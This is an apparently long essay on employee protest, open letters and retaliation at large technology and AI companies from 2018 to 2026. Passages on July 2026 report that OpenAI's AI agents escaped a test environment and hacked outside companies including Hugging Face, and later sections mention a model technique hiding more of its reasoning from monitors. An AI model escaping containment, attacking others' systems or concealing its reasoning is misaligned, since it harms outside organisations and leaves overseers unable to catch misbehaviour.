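In April 2019, Amazon employees published a letter asking the company for a plan to cut its carbon emissions. About 8,700 eventually signed it by name. In September, the day before many of them were due to walk out, Amazon promised to reach net zero emissions by 2040. That was less than they wanted, and Amazon didn't credit them, but the timing suggests the planned walkout had some influence.

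Amazon then warned two of the organisers, the designers Emily Cunningham and Maren Costa, that it could dismiss them for speaking publicly about the company without approval. In January 2020 more than 350 employees jointly and deliberately broke the same rule by posting criticisms of Amazon under their own names. Amazon is not known to have dismissed any of them for doing so. In April, after Cunningham and Costa had advocated for warehouse workers during the pandemic, Amazon dismissed both and said they had repeatedly violated its policies.

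Their numbers seem to have protected most of the January protesters, because dismissing 350 people at once would have been expensive and embarrassing. Amazon dismissed the two organisers less than three months later, so the numbers protected them only briefly, if at all. Their legal complaint accused Amazon of "discriminatory enforcement" of its rules on communication and solicitation, Gizmodo reported.

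The labour board found in April 2021 that the dismissals were illegal (Day, 2021, *Amazon violated law in firing employee activists, NLRB says*). Amazon settled in September and, by the two women's account, had to pay their lost wages and tell its technology and warehouse workers nationwide that it could not dismiss people for organising (Insurance Journal, 2021, *Amazon Reaches Private Settlement With Workers Who Criticized Warehouse Conditions*). Unlike Google's secret settlement, that notice could change what other employees believed about their own risk. Tim Bray, a vice-president and one of Amazon's senior engineers, had resigned in protest at the dismissals and said that leaving would cost him more than $1 million.

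In late November 2025, more than 1,000 Amazon employees signed a letter warning that the company's AI strategy threatened jobs, democracy and the environment. They signed anonymously, and Amazon responded by defending its investments (Shibu, 2025, *Amazon Employees Say Its AI Strategy Threatens Jobs and the Environment*). The dismissals of 2020 might explain the drop from 8,700 named signatures to about 1,000 anonymous ones. But Amazon had also announced 14,000 office job cuts a month before the letter, which gave employees a more recent reason to hide their names.

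### Microsoft and the Israeli military

Microsoft dismissed two employees in October 2024, hours after they had organised a vigil at its headquarters for Palestinians killed in Gaza. It cited "internal policy" without giving details. One of them, Abdo Mohamed, had two months to find a new job or lose his right to stay in the United States, according to ABC News' *Microsoft fires employees who organized vigil for Palestinians killed in Gaza*. The other, Hossam Nasr, stayed active in No Azure for Apartheid, a group that wants Microsoft to stop supplying the Israeli military. (Azure is Microsoft's cloud service.)

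In April 2025 two employees interrupted Microsoft's 50th anniversary celebrations. Microsoft dismissed one of them, Ibtihal Aboussad, telling her that she could have raised her concerns confidentially with a manager and that her conduct had been "aggressive and disruptive", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The other, Vaniya Agrawal, had already given notice and was due to leave on 11 April, but Microsoft made her resignation take effect four days earlier. In May the company dismissed Joe Lopez, who had shouted at its chief executive during a speech.

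The protests grew more disruptive in August. Activists camped at Microsoft's headquarters, and on 26 August police arrested seven people who had occupied the office of its president, Brad Smith. Only two of the seven were current employees, according to TRT World's *Microsoft fires two more employees over pro-Palestine protests*. Microsoft dismissed both, along with two people who had joined the encampment, citing safety concerns and serious breaches of policy.

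On 25 September Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Nasr told KIRO 7 that this was "validation that direct action works" (*One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties*, 2026). Smith, Microsoft's president, instead thanked The Guardian in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (2025). The newspaper had reported on 6 August that an Israeli military unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. Smith acknowledged that many employees cared about the subject but did not mention the protests.

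Neither man is neutral. Claiming a victory helps an organiser recruit, and an executive who credits a sit-in may encourage another. The dates somewhat favour Smith's explanation. Microsoft announced its review on 15 August, four days before the encampment, so the encampment can't have caused it. The campaign had also been running for over a year before The Guardian's report, and Microsoft acted within two months of the report. But earlier protests may have made the company more responsive to the report, and the August protests may have affected what it did with the review's findings.

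The inquiry ended in June 2026. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* lists employees among those who raised concerns with the company. It describes stricter reviews of national security contracts and a new channel for staff to report misuse of technology anonymously. But Microsoft still sells cloud and AI services to the ministry, so the campaigners' main demand remains unmet.

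Protesters disrupted Microsoft's developer conference that month for the third year in a row. A technician at one of its data centres in Italy resigned in an email to thousands of colleagues, according to Republic World's *Microsoft Worker Quits With Shocking Mass Email*. He believed the 2025 encampment had helped end the services, and he urged colleagues to sign a petition and consider withdrawing their labour. He evidently knew of both the dismissals and the partial victory, but the victory seems to have influenced him more.

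| Protest | Participants and tactics | Concession | Punishment | Company's stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Maven, 2018 | Over 4,000 signed; at least 12 resigned | Contract not renewed; weapons pledge | None known | None |
| Google walkout, 2018 | About 20,000 walked out | New harassment policies | Two organisers reported demotion or reassignment | Changes in their roles were not retaliation |
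| Google, 2019 | Internal campaigns on border work and labour rights | None known | 5 dismissed | Breaches of data security |
| Google, Gebru, 2020–2021 | Nearly 2,700 employees signed | Apology; new procedures | Mitchell dismissed | She had moved confidential files |
| Google, Nimbus, 2024 | Sit-ins at two offices; rallies outside | None | 28 to about 50 dismissed | Disruption inside buildings |
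| Amazon, climate and warehouses, 2019–2020 | About 8,700 signed; walkout; over 350 broke a speech rule | Emissions pledge | 2 organisers dismissed | Repeated breaches of policy |
| Amazon, AI, 2025 | Over 1,000 signed anonymously | None known | None known | None |
| Microsoft, 2024–2025 | Vigil, interruptions, encampment, office occupation | Some services cut; new reviews | 8 dismissed; 1 resignation brought forward | Breaches of policy; disruption; safety |

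### Whether companies punish organisers and spare signers

The letters about Maven, climate, Gebru and Amazon's AI strategy together drew more than 16,000 signatures, and no company is known to have dismissed anyone just for signing. The Environmental Protection Agency, by contrast, put most of its named signers on leave.

Organisers have run a much greater risk than other participants. At least two of the seven walkout organisers reported retaliation. If Google had picked two of the 20,000 participants at random, the chance of both being organisers would have been about one in ten million. That rules out chance, but organisers also find it easier to get a reporter's attention, so retaliation against them is more likely to be reported. Employees told other stories of retaliation at the meeting in April 2019, and a participant whose manager quietly gave her a bad review would probably never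 appear in the news.

The claim is also too narrow, because several of the people punished have not been shown to have organised anything. Companies dismissed people who occupied offices, interrupted speeches, opened documents or searched emails. Like organisers, each of them did something individually identifiable that the company could describe as misconduct. A signature is harder to describe that way, especially when thousands of colleagues have also signed.

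This pattern resembles the model in which the employer chooses whom to punish. Organisers may also still be at risk after most participants have stopped protesting. Google acted against the organisers of its walkout, and Amazon against those of its climate campaign, months after the protests peaked.

Dismissal can also free people to keep protesting. Nasr no longer had a job at Microsoft to lose, and he says police arrested him at two of the August 2025 protests. The other five people arrested in Smith's office were former employees or outsiders. Microsoft's dismissals may well have frightened current staff, but they also reduced the company's power over some of its most determined critics.

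### Whether companies became readier to dismiss

Google is not known to have dismissed anyone over the protests of 2018, but it dismissed five employees over protests in 2019 and at least 28 in 2024. Amazon and Microsoft also dismissed protesters in later years. But protesters changed their tactics over the same period, so the totals alone can't show that the companies became less tolerant. Google might have dismissed the 2018 protesters too if they had occupied an executive's office for most of a working day, as some later protesters did.

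When similar tactics are compared, signing a letter doesn't seem to have become much more dangerous at these companies, but organising does. In 2019 more than 200 Microsoft employees signed a letter against supplying headsets to the US Army, and the company kept the contract but is not known to have dismissed any of them. Among organisers, the five Google employees dismissed in 2019, the two dismissed at Amazon and the two who held the vigil at Microsoft had not occupied any offices. If Google's accusations about data security were true, though, its five cases are weaker evidence of a change in attitude.

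A weaker job market could also explain harsher treatment. It makes dismissed employees easier to replace and raises their loss *L*, because they take longer to find another job. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Beatrice Nolan, 2026), Laura Nolan, a former Google engineer who resigned over Maven, blames layoffs for employees' loss of influence. This explanation fits 2024, the year after Google cut 12,000 jobs, but not November 2019, when Google dismissed four engineers even though US unemployment was near its lowest level in 50 years.

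The job market may explain why companies made few concessions better than it explains why they dismissed employees. In 2018 Google had to worry that engineers would leave for a competitor they considered more ethical. By 2026, when about 1,000 employees signed a letter against its new Pentagon contract, OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms. Threatening to resign therefore gave employees less leverage, and Google kept the contract.

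Laura Nolan also says that Google learned from Maven to restrict internal communication, closing many mailing lists and its internal social network. An anonymous DeepMind researcher told Fortune that some colleagues had not even heard of the 2026 letter. The 4,000 Maven signers made up nearly 5% of the workforce of Google's parent company, while signers of the 2026 letter made up about 0.5%. Fear could explain some of that fall, but so could employees not knowing about the letter. An employer can therefore make the next protest smaller by closing its internal forums, without dismissing anyone.

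Harsher punishment and more disruptive tactics may also reinforce each other. When a company ignores petitions, employees with moderate objections tend to give up, while the most committed look for a tactic it can't ignore. If they hold a sit-in, the company can then fire them for a reason that many of their colleagues will accept.

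## Open letters by AI company employees, 2023 to 2026

Between November 2023 and July 2026, staff at the leading AI companies wrote five prominent open letters and a court brief. The smallest letter had 13 signers and the largest nearly 1,400. Management welcomed some of the letters and ignored others, so it is hard to tell whether large numbers protected the signers. No report shows Google, Amazon or Microsoft dismissing anyone just for signing a letter.

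### Almost all of OpenAI, November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 500 employees soon signed a letter that called the board incompetent, demanded that its members resign and threatened to leave, according to KRON4's *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to quit after CEO Sam Altman booted*. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Staffers Responsible for Safety Are Jumping Ship* (2024) puts the eventual number of signatories at 738 of 770 employees, or 96%. Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, which made the threat credible. Altman returned within days, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

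The signers were defying the board, but they were also supporting Altman, who would probably be their boss again. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed even though he had helped to remove him. An employee who expected Altman to return had more reason to worry about not signing than about signing, and the risk to each holdout grew as more people signed. If Altman had wanted to punish three non-signers at random, each of the 270 people who hadn't signed when the count was 500 would have faced a risk of about 1%. At 738 signatures, the risk for each of the remaining 32 would have been about 9%.

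The 96% may therefore overstate how many employees wanted Altman back. Obsolete's *End of an Era* mentions a signer who changed their mind after more information came out, but that person may have been sincere when they signed.

There is no good evidence that Altman punished employees who didn't sign the letter. Gizmodo checked an early copy, with 702 names, against a list of people who had left by May 2024. Six of those who had left were missing from that copy, though some may have signed later. One was Jan Leike, who had led a team working on how to control very capable AI. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* notes that Leike had also called on the board to resign and said he left over the company's priorities. Sutskever, who did sign, quit the same week as Leike. OpenAI reportedly dismissed another of the six, Leopold Aschenbrenner, over an alleged leak. People who distrusted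 Altman in November may simply have been more likely to leave by May.

### Thirteen signers, June 2024

No current OpenAI employee signed *A Right to Warn* by name, although nearly everyone at the company had signed a letter by name seven months earlier. Six of the 13 signers were anonymous, The Hill reported. Four of them still worked at OpenAI, and the other two were former employees. Those two could no longer be fired, so they presumably feared something else, such as a lawsuit or trouble finding work.

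The signers asked AI companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks and to set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent organisation. They also asked companies to support open criticism and not to retaliate against people who raised concerns. Some signers feared retaliation "given the history of such cases across the industry", so earlier cases had evidently raised their estimate of *p*.

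OpenAI replied that it agreed "rigorous debate is crucial", according to Engadget. A company can easily say this without changing any contract. Google DeepMind's lifetime ban on criticism, which its staff discovered in 2026, was the kind of clause the letter had asked companies to give up.

Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* described a familiar pattern at technology companies, in which idealistic employees speak out and the company breaks up their team and says the work now belongs to everyone. OpenAI had broken up Leike's team in May, so its remaining safety staff had a recent example of this.

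### Letters against military contracts, February to April 2026

*We Will Not Be Divided*, a February 2026 letter from Google and OpenAI staff, supported Anthropic's limits on military use. One of its aims was to "create shared understanding" among staff of rival companies, as quoted in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* soon reported more than 450 signers, almost 400 of them from Google. About half of all signers had given their names. A Korean newspaper report, 김 (2026), *우리는 분열하지 않는다*, put the total at 957 by 4 March.

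The people who started this letter did not work for either company, so neither could dismiss them. This avoided the problem of an employer punishing organisers first.

At OpenAI, it was hard to tell whether signing the letter counted as dissent. On 27 February Altman told staff that the company would keep to the same limits as Anthropic, so signers briefly agreed with their chief executive. Then Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon collapsed, and within hours OpenAI made its own deal, apparently on terms Anthropic had rejected. Nolan (2026), in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*, reports that OpenAI's head of hardware and robotics resigned over the deal. After public criticism, OpenAI added a ban on domestic surveillance to its policy, so the signers may have got part of what they wanted.

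The government meanwhile labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", a designation it had previously used only for foreign companies. In March more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, filed a brief supporting Anthropic's legal challenge to the label. They signed in a personal capacity. Alex Turner had asked Dean to join. According to *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner had also organised a petition, signed by over 250 DeepMind employees, urging Dean to fight for Anthropic's limits.

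Google would have found it awkward to punish a junior researcher for signing the same brief as its chief scientist. However, the brief was aimed at the government, and it did not require Google to give up a contract.

While Google was still negotiating a deal with the Pentagon, its staff sent their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, a letter on 27 April asking him to refuse all classified work for the department, according to Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). The request went further than the February letter, which had opposed only two uses. The signers argued that secrecy would prevent them from knowing how the military used their technology, as Quartz's *600 Google employees are urging CEO Sundar Pichai* (2026) reported. More than 580 people had signed when the letter was sent, including over 20 directors and vice-presidents, according to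 The Next Web. The total later reached about 1,000.

Google signed the deal anyway. Turner wrote in Transformer that the company never announced it internally and that he learned of it from a group chat at 11:45 pm. Signing quietly made the deal less likely to become common knowledge. Several employees, including Turner, still criticized it publicly, Fortune (2026) reported.

### Pacing the Frontier, July 2026

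On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked at least two outside companies. A week later, employees of several AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that AI systems might soon automate AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools to "deliberately pace" such development.

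*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) contains a copy of the list saved on the first day, with 1,134 signers, 867 named and 267 anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of them, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. The total had reached 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*) and eventually rose to at least 1,386, so more than four fifths of the signers had signed by the first day. Employees had already been circulating the petition before its release (Metz and Ghaffary, *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*). Because the petition launched with a long list, nobody had to be the only public signer while waiting for others to join.

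The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several of his co-founders; the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division; and Google's vice-president for AI safety. Altman was not on the first-day list, but he told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the petition. Google issued a general statement about developing AI safely, which Metz and Ghaffary quote. Meta declined to comment, according to Gold, in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*.

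The share of staff who signed was highest where management was most supportive. The counts below, from the evening of 28 July, come from thezvi's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, which uses LinkedIn to estimate each company's headcount.

| Company | Management's position | Signers | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Endorsed the letter; chief executive signed | 546 | 9.8% |
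| OpenAI | Endorsed the letter; chief scientist signed | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google DeepMind | General statement about safety; some executives signed | 199 | 1.9% |

Managers' support may have made employees more willing to sign, but Anthropic also attracts people who worry about AI risk, and they might have signed anyway. The organisers may also have reached more people there. The staff estimates are rough. Jasmine Wang, an OpenAI researcher who signed, guessed that 8–10% of all employees at the leading companies had signed, about twice the 4% calculated from these three companies' figures.

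At OpenAI in 2023, the few employees who hadn't signed stood out. In July 2026, about 90% of Anthropic's staff had not signed, so a missing name revealed very little. Some junior employees may still have felt pressure to agree with Amodei, but the low turnout suggests the pressure wasn't strong.

John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that companies might need ways to coordinate. Jeff Klingner, a Google engineer, similarly thought that coordination would become possible once people in the United States, China and the various companies saw that the others also wanted to slow down. Both men were addressing the fear that a company that slows down alone may lose to its rivals, rather than employees' fear of dismissal. To overcome that fear, each company needs to know that the others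 are willing to slow down too.

### How modest wording widened support

The letter called for the means to slow AI development, without saying that anyone should use them. People who wanted an immediate halt could sign it as a first step, and people who expected never to need a slowdown could sign it as a precaution. According to thezvi, it also helped that the letter used the word "pacing" instead of "pause" or "shutdown" and did not spell out the worst dangers.

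The signers' public comments show how widely they disagreed:

- Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that companies must coordinate to slow the race if humanity is to survive.
- David Clyde, also of OpenAI, was afraid of every future he could see without a negotiated slowdown soon.
- Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think that the current pace was dangerous yet.
- Danny Sawyer of Google thought that pacing could do more harm than good if governments or companies handled it badly. He preferred a plan prepared in advance to one improvised in a crisis.
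- Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advanced.

A letter demanding an immediate slowdown would have lost the support of at least the last three. But because the actual letter was vague, each signature revealed less about what the signer wanted. Lauren Deason of Meta signed but asked for much more clarity on what "pacing" meant. Peter Wildeford, who works on AI policy and had spoken to many signers, told Nolan that they did not want a pause (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

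Some readers thought the signers had asked for more than they had. Gold reported for CNN that the signers urged the government to slow AI development. Gao may have welcomed this, but it attributed to Moore a position he had rejected in his comment. People who sign a vague letter take some risk that colleagues and managers will assume they agree with its strongest interpretation.

### A prediction of fewer than 50

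In an October 2025 forum debate about whether staff at AI companies should speak out, one participant wanted them to say publicly that they would rather everyone stopped, including their own employer. A safety researcher at Google DeepMind replied that he would be "pretty shocked" if more than 50 of the thousands of employees would do so. Nine months later, *Pacing the Frontier* was released with 1,134 signers, including him.

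The July letter does not show that he had underestimated his colleagues by a factor of more than 20, because it made a weaker statement than the 2025 proposal. The proposal asked employees to say that their company should not be doing its main work and that they wished someone would stop it. The letter asked a government to prepare for a decision that it might never take, so Amodei could sign it and continue training models the next day without contradicting himself. A few of those who commented on their signatures came close to the stronger statement. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell of Anthropic, for example, called the industry's attempt to build things smarter than humans "insane and suicidal", especially without international governance. The number of employees who would publicly ask for everyone to stop could still be below 50, or it could be several hundred.

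Circumstances had also changed. In June, Anthropic had called for a coordinated way to pause development, and the hacking incident made the danger easier to picture. An employee whose comments on the subject would have embarrassed her company in October 2025 could have been repeating its official position by July.

The researcher had not been very worried about dismissal, since he thought a company would be unwise to create a martyr. He expected a subtler consequence, that senior managers would come to see safety staff as troublemakers and stop listening to them. By signing the July letter themselves, executives removed most of that risk, at least for this one request. They would be much less likely to sign a letter demanding that their company stop.

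### Comparing the letters

The table uses the latest count of signers for each document, but the anonymous shares for February and July 2026 come from earlier counts.

| Letter | Signers | Anonymous | Request | Management's stance | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff, November 2023 | 738 | Not reported | Board to resign and Altman to return | Board opposed; chief scientist signed | Altman returned |
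| *A Right to Warn*, June 2024 | 13 | 46% | Freedom to warn about risks | OpenAI welcomed debate | Google DeepMind still had a lifetime ban on criticism in 2026 |
| *We Will Not Be Divided*, February 2026 | 957 | About 50% | Refuse two military uses | Altman initially promised the same limits | OpenAI made a deal, then banned domestic surveillance in its policy |
| Court brief, March 2026 | Over 30 | Not reported | Support for Anthropic's case against the government | Google's chief scientist signed | Case still open in May |
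| Google staff, April 2026 | About 1,000 | Not reported | Refuse classified work | Google wanted the contract | Google signed the deal |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | 1,386 | 24% | Build tools for pacing AI | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it | More public calls for a slowdown, including from executives |

The share of signers who stayed anonymous was about half as large in July as in February. The most obvious explanation is that management approved of the July letter, whereas the February signers were asking their employers to turn down a powerful customer. Between 45% and 81% of the signers of the federal agencies' letters in 2025 withheld their names. The anonymous shares for *A Right to Warn* and the February letter were near the bottom of that range, and the share for *Pacing the Frontier* was well below it.

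Anonymity is a poor measure of how much people fear their employer. Dozens of Anthropic employees signed the July letter anonymously even though their chief executive had signed it by name, so they are very unlikely to have feared dismissal for signing. They may have worried about online harassment, a future employer or an immigration official, or simply disliked having their names on public lists. If a quarter of signers stay anonymous even when their managers approve, perhaps only the additional quarter who did so in February were anonymous because of the dispute with the Pentagon.

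The share of signers who stayed anonymous also leaves out people who were too afraid to sign at all. All four current OpenAI employees who signed *A Right to Warn* did so anonymously, but with so few signers, the percentage is much less informative than the number itself.

### Whether the letters made signing safer

No report shows a company punishing anyone for signing *Pacing the Frontier*. But OpenAI dismissed Wang in October, along with two other researchers whom one observer called central to the letter. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information, which they dispute, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

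The July letter is a weak test of whether large numbers protect signers, because signing it probably carried little risk however many people signed. If only Amodei and ten junior employees had signed at Anthropic, those ten would have been about as safe as the 533 on the first-day list. The letter shows only that employees are safe when they agree with management. It is somewhat better evidence at Google and Meta, which did not endorse it, but executives signed there too.

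The April letter is the best test of retaliation risk among the six documents, because its signers opposed a contract that Google wanted and addressed their own chief executive. News coverage doesn't mention any punishment for signing it, the February letter or the March brief. But much of that coverage appeared within days, too early to record a blocked promotion or a bad annual review.

Even if Google dismissed none of the April letter's 1,000 or so signers, it probably made one decision about how to treat the whole group, and it could decide differently about the next letter. The lack of dismissals is therefore closer to one observation than to a thousand. It would be stronger evidence if each signer had faced a separate risk. In that case, a 0.3% risk of dismissal for each would have left only a 5% chance of nobody losing their job, and a signer with $4 million at stake could put her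 expected loss from dismissal at no more than about $12,000.

Google's restraint may have had causes other than the number of signers. The company isn't known to have punished signers of the 2018 letter about Project Maven either, so it may tolerate petitions of any size. In April 2026 tolerance was easy, since Google got the contract anyway. The directors and vice-presidents who signed may also have protected junior signers more than several hundred additional engineers would have. Separating these explanations would require a small letter by junior staff against something management badly wanted. *A Right to Warn* comes closest, but most of the current employees who signed it hid their names.

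Turner's case is slightly more reassuring for organisers. He ran the petition to Dean and criticised the Pentagon deal under his own name, and he stayed at Google until he chose to resign. Dean left in the summer, although Pichai tried to keep him.

Seeing signers go unpunished could still change what employees believe about their own risk. In the forum debate of October 2025, a former OpenAI employee recalled a "vague miasma of fear" about speaking publicly while he worked there. In hindsight, he often could not identify anything specific that had been worth fearing. Employees with similar fears might learn from the April letter that signing is safer than they thought. They could also read too much into the July letter and assume that a company that let them ask the government for pacing tools would be as tolerant of criticism of its own products.

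Sofia Liguori and Andreas Kirsch signed *Pacing the Frontier* by name while they worked at Google. Less than three months later, both had resigned and were publicly challenging the company's contracts. Signing may have made the next step easier, just as refusing one request made the Palermo students more likely to refuse another. But it is at least as likely that people willing to resign in protest are also willing to sign letters.

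## Resignations and dismissals at AI companies, 2024 to 2026

A resignation or dismissal concerns one person, so colleagues can see roughly what she lost by dissenting before they decide what to do themselves. When a thousand people sign a letter, their employer can treat them all alike, so nobody learns much about the consequences of one signature.

### Two departures from OpenAI in 2024

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, lost his job at OpenAI in April 2024. *OpenAI #8*, by thezvi, summarises his account that he had refused to sign the letter demanding that the board resign and had written a memo criticising the company's cybersecurity. He says he received a formal warning after giving the memo to board members. In a podcast interview that June, he said OpenAI had dismissed him for leaking, and that the leak was a planning document he had sent to three outside researchers for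 feedback after removing sensitive details. OpenAI later said his security warnings had not led to his departure.

Other employees also complained about security, mostly anonymously. The Indian Express's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* relied on five unnamed people to describe warnings to OpenAI's leaders and board. Aschenbrenner's dismissal may have made people more cautious, but some of these warnings came before it, and confidentiality duties would also explain the anonymity.

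Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on OpenAI's governance team, resigned the same month. In a post quoted in Techopedia's *OpenAI Defends its Safeguards and Safety Record*, he explained that he had lost confidence that the company would develop advanced AI responsibly. OpenAI asked him to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage it. He refused, which put nearly $2 million in vested shares at risk, according to Sayidali and colleagues.

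Reporters published the terms in mid-May, and OpenAI backed down within days. According to CapEdge, Altman had said by August that the company had removed its non-disparagement clauses and the provisions that let it cancel vested shares.

This is the clearest case at an AI company of one person lowering the cost of dissent for others. A hypothetical colleague with the same shares might be willing to give up $50,000 to be free to criticise OpenAI after leaving. Under the old terms, she would have signed away that freedom because refusing could have cost her $2 million. Under the new terms, she could keep her shares and still criticise the company.

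Kokotajlo's refusal helped so many people because the threat was a standard policy. Once reporters had described it, every current employee knew what to expect on leaving, and OpenAI could hardly drop it for him alone. But employers decide dismissals one at a time. If public pressure had persuaded OpenAI to rehire Aschenbrenner, the next person to write a critical memo would still have had to guess how managers would react.

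The names on *A Right to Warn*, published less than three weeks after the terms became public, fit this explanation. Most of the former OpenAI employees who signed it gave their names, but none of the current ones did. OpenAI's reversal had made former employees' shares safer, but not current employees' jobs.

That summer, employees warned that OpenAI had rushed the safety tests of its latest model, and anonymous whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, according to Whistleblowers Blog. Kokotajlo's example may have encouraged them, but they may also have been reacting to the events that made him leave. Platformer judged in June that most of their colleagues seemed content, so not everyone who stayed quiet was necessarily afraid.

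OpenAI could still influence what its researchers published. In August 2024, Kokotajlo told Fortune about a "chilling effect" on colleagues who wanted to publish work on the risks of advanced AI, and about the growing influence of communications and lobbying staff. Tom Cunningham resigned in 2025 with a similar complaint about economic research. At least one other member of his team left within a few months, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. OpenAI denied suppressing research and said it had expanded its economic work.

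### The executive who opposed erotica on ChatGPT

In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a safety executive who had opposed a plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica and had raised concerns about children's safety. OpenAI said it dismissed her for discriminating against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*.

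In the week the executive's dismissal became public, an OpenAI researcher resigned and explained in The New York Times that she feared advertising in ChatGPT could be used to manipulate people. The dismissal did not silence everyone, but her complaint was different from the executive's, and there is no sign that one case influenced the other.

An accusation of this kind can also discourage colleagues from defending the person dismissed. They usually can't know what happened between two other people, and anyone who takes her side may seem not to take a discrimination complaint seriously. The social harm *S* of supporting her therefore rises whether or not the accusation is true.

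### Jacob Coxon's warning

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI over the previous three years, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He wrote on X that the two companies were racing to build AI that could improve itself and were "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). He urged other researchers to consider using the moment to demand different conditions.

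Coxon also said that people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, replied that he and others there did worry about this. He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade, The National reported. By largely confirming Coxon's description of his colleagues, Hubinger made it harder to dismiss as exaggerated.

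Hubinger backed the warning about the danger but not the accusation that Anthropic was behaving irresponsibly. This probably made his reply much safer, because Anthropic's executives had warned of extreme risks for years. No report shows the company punishing him for the post. Coxon later stood by his warning in testimony, according to the title of a video accompanying CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026).

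Company leaders also moved towards Coxon's position. In the weeks after his resignation, Amodei and Altman both endorsed slowing the most advanced AI research. On 12 September Altman said that OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving independent evaluators "employee-like access". This shift can't be credited to Coxon alone, because OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had warned the day before Coxon resigned that the world was unprepared for rapid progress in AI. Both men spoke after OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July.

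METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, also influenced Coxon. Its report on the hack alarmed him, and he resigned days after it came out. Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI for that investigation.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI, October 2026

OpenAI dismissed Korbak and two other members of its safety staff, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October. All three had been outspoken. Wang had coined the term "pacing", which the organisers of the July petition adopted. Balesni was trying to get AI companies to agree not to build models whose written reasoning people can't read, because researchers use that reasoning to catch misbehaviour. Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy that he was allowed to say so.

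The dismissals grew out of a search for a leak. On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that hid more of its reasoning. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times, reports that security staff then called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The staff found disappearing messages in chats on the app Signal with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. Balesni says they named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker, but Greenblatt denies being the leaker. About a week later, OpenAI dismissed the three in meetings that all began at 2 pm.

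The researchers say that OpenAI gave them reasons only verbally:

| Researcher | Reason the researcher reports | Researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He communicated with METR through unsanctioned channels | Talking to METR was his job, and he followed the policies of the time |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He had permission to discuss his proposal with Greenblatt and removed company secrets first |
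| Wang | She repeatedly opened an executive's email | She had asked for her access to be removed, opened a sensitive email by mistake and reported it within minutes |

On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety committees. They denied being the source of the article about Astra and said it had harmed their own efforts to reach an agreement among companies. They asked OpenAI to let outside auditors work inside the company, keep its models' reasoning readable, and set clear rules for contact with outside safety groups.

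OpenAI replied the next day that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said that the breach of trust went beyond what the letter described, that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and that it forgave mistakes made in good faith. The full statement appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The company told KJZZ that all three had broken its policies more than once. A spokeswoman told the Journal that Signal was not an approved channel but that its use was not the only reason for the dismissals. She added that Wang's access to the email account was not itself a problem.

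OpenAI has not said publicly what information the researchers mishandled, who received it or which policies they broke. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information in the investigation concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. The researchers had heard rumours about a board-level memo that someone had shared, but they say OpenAI never raised it with them.

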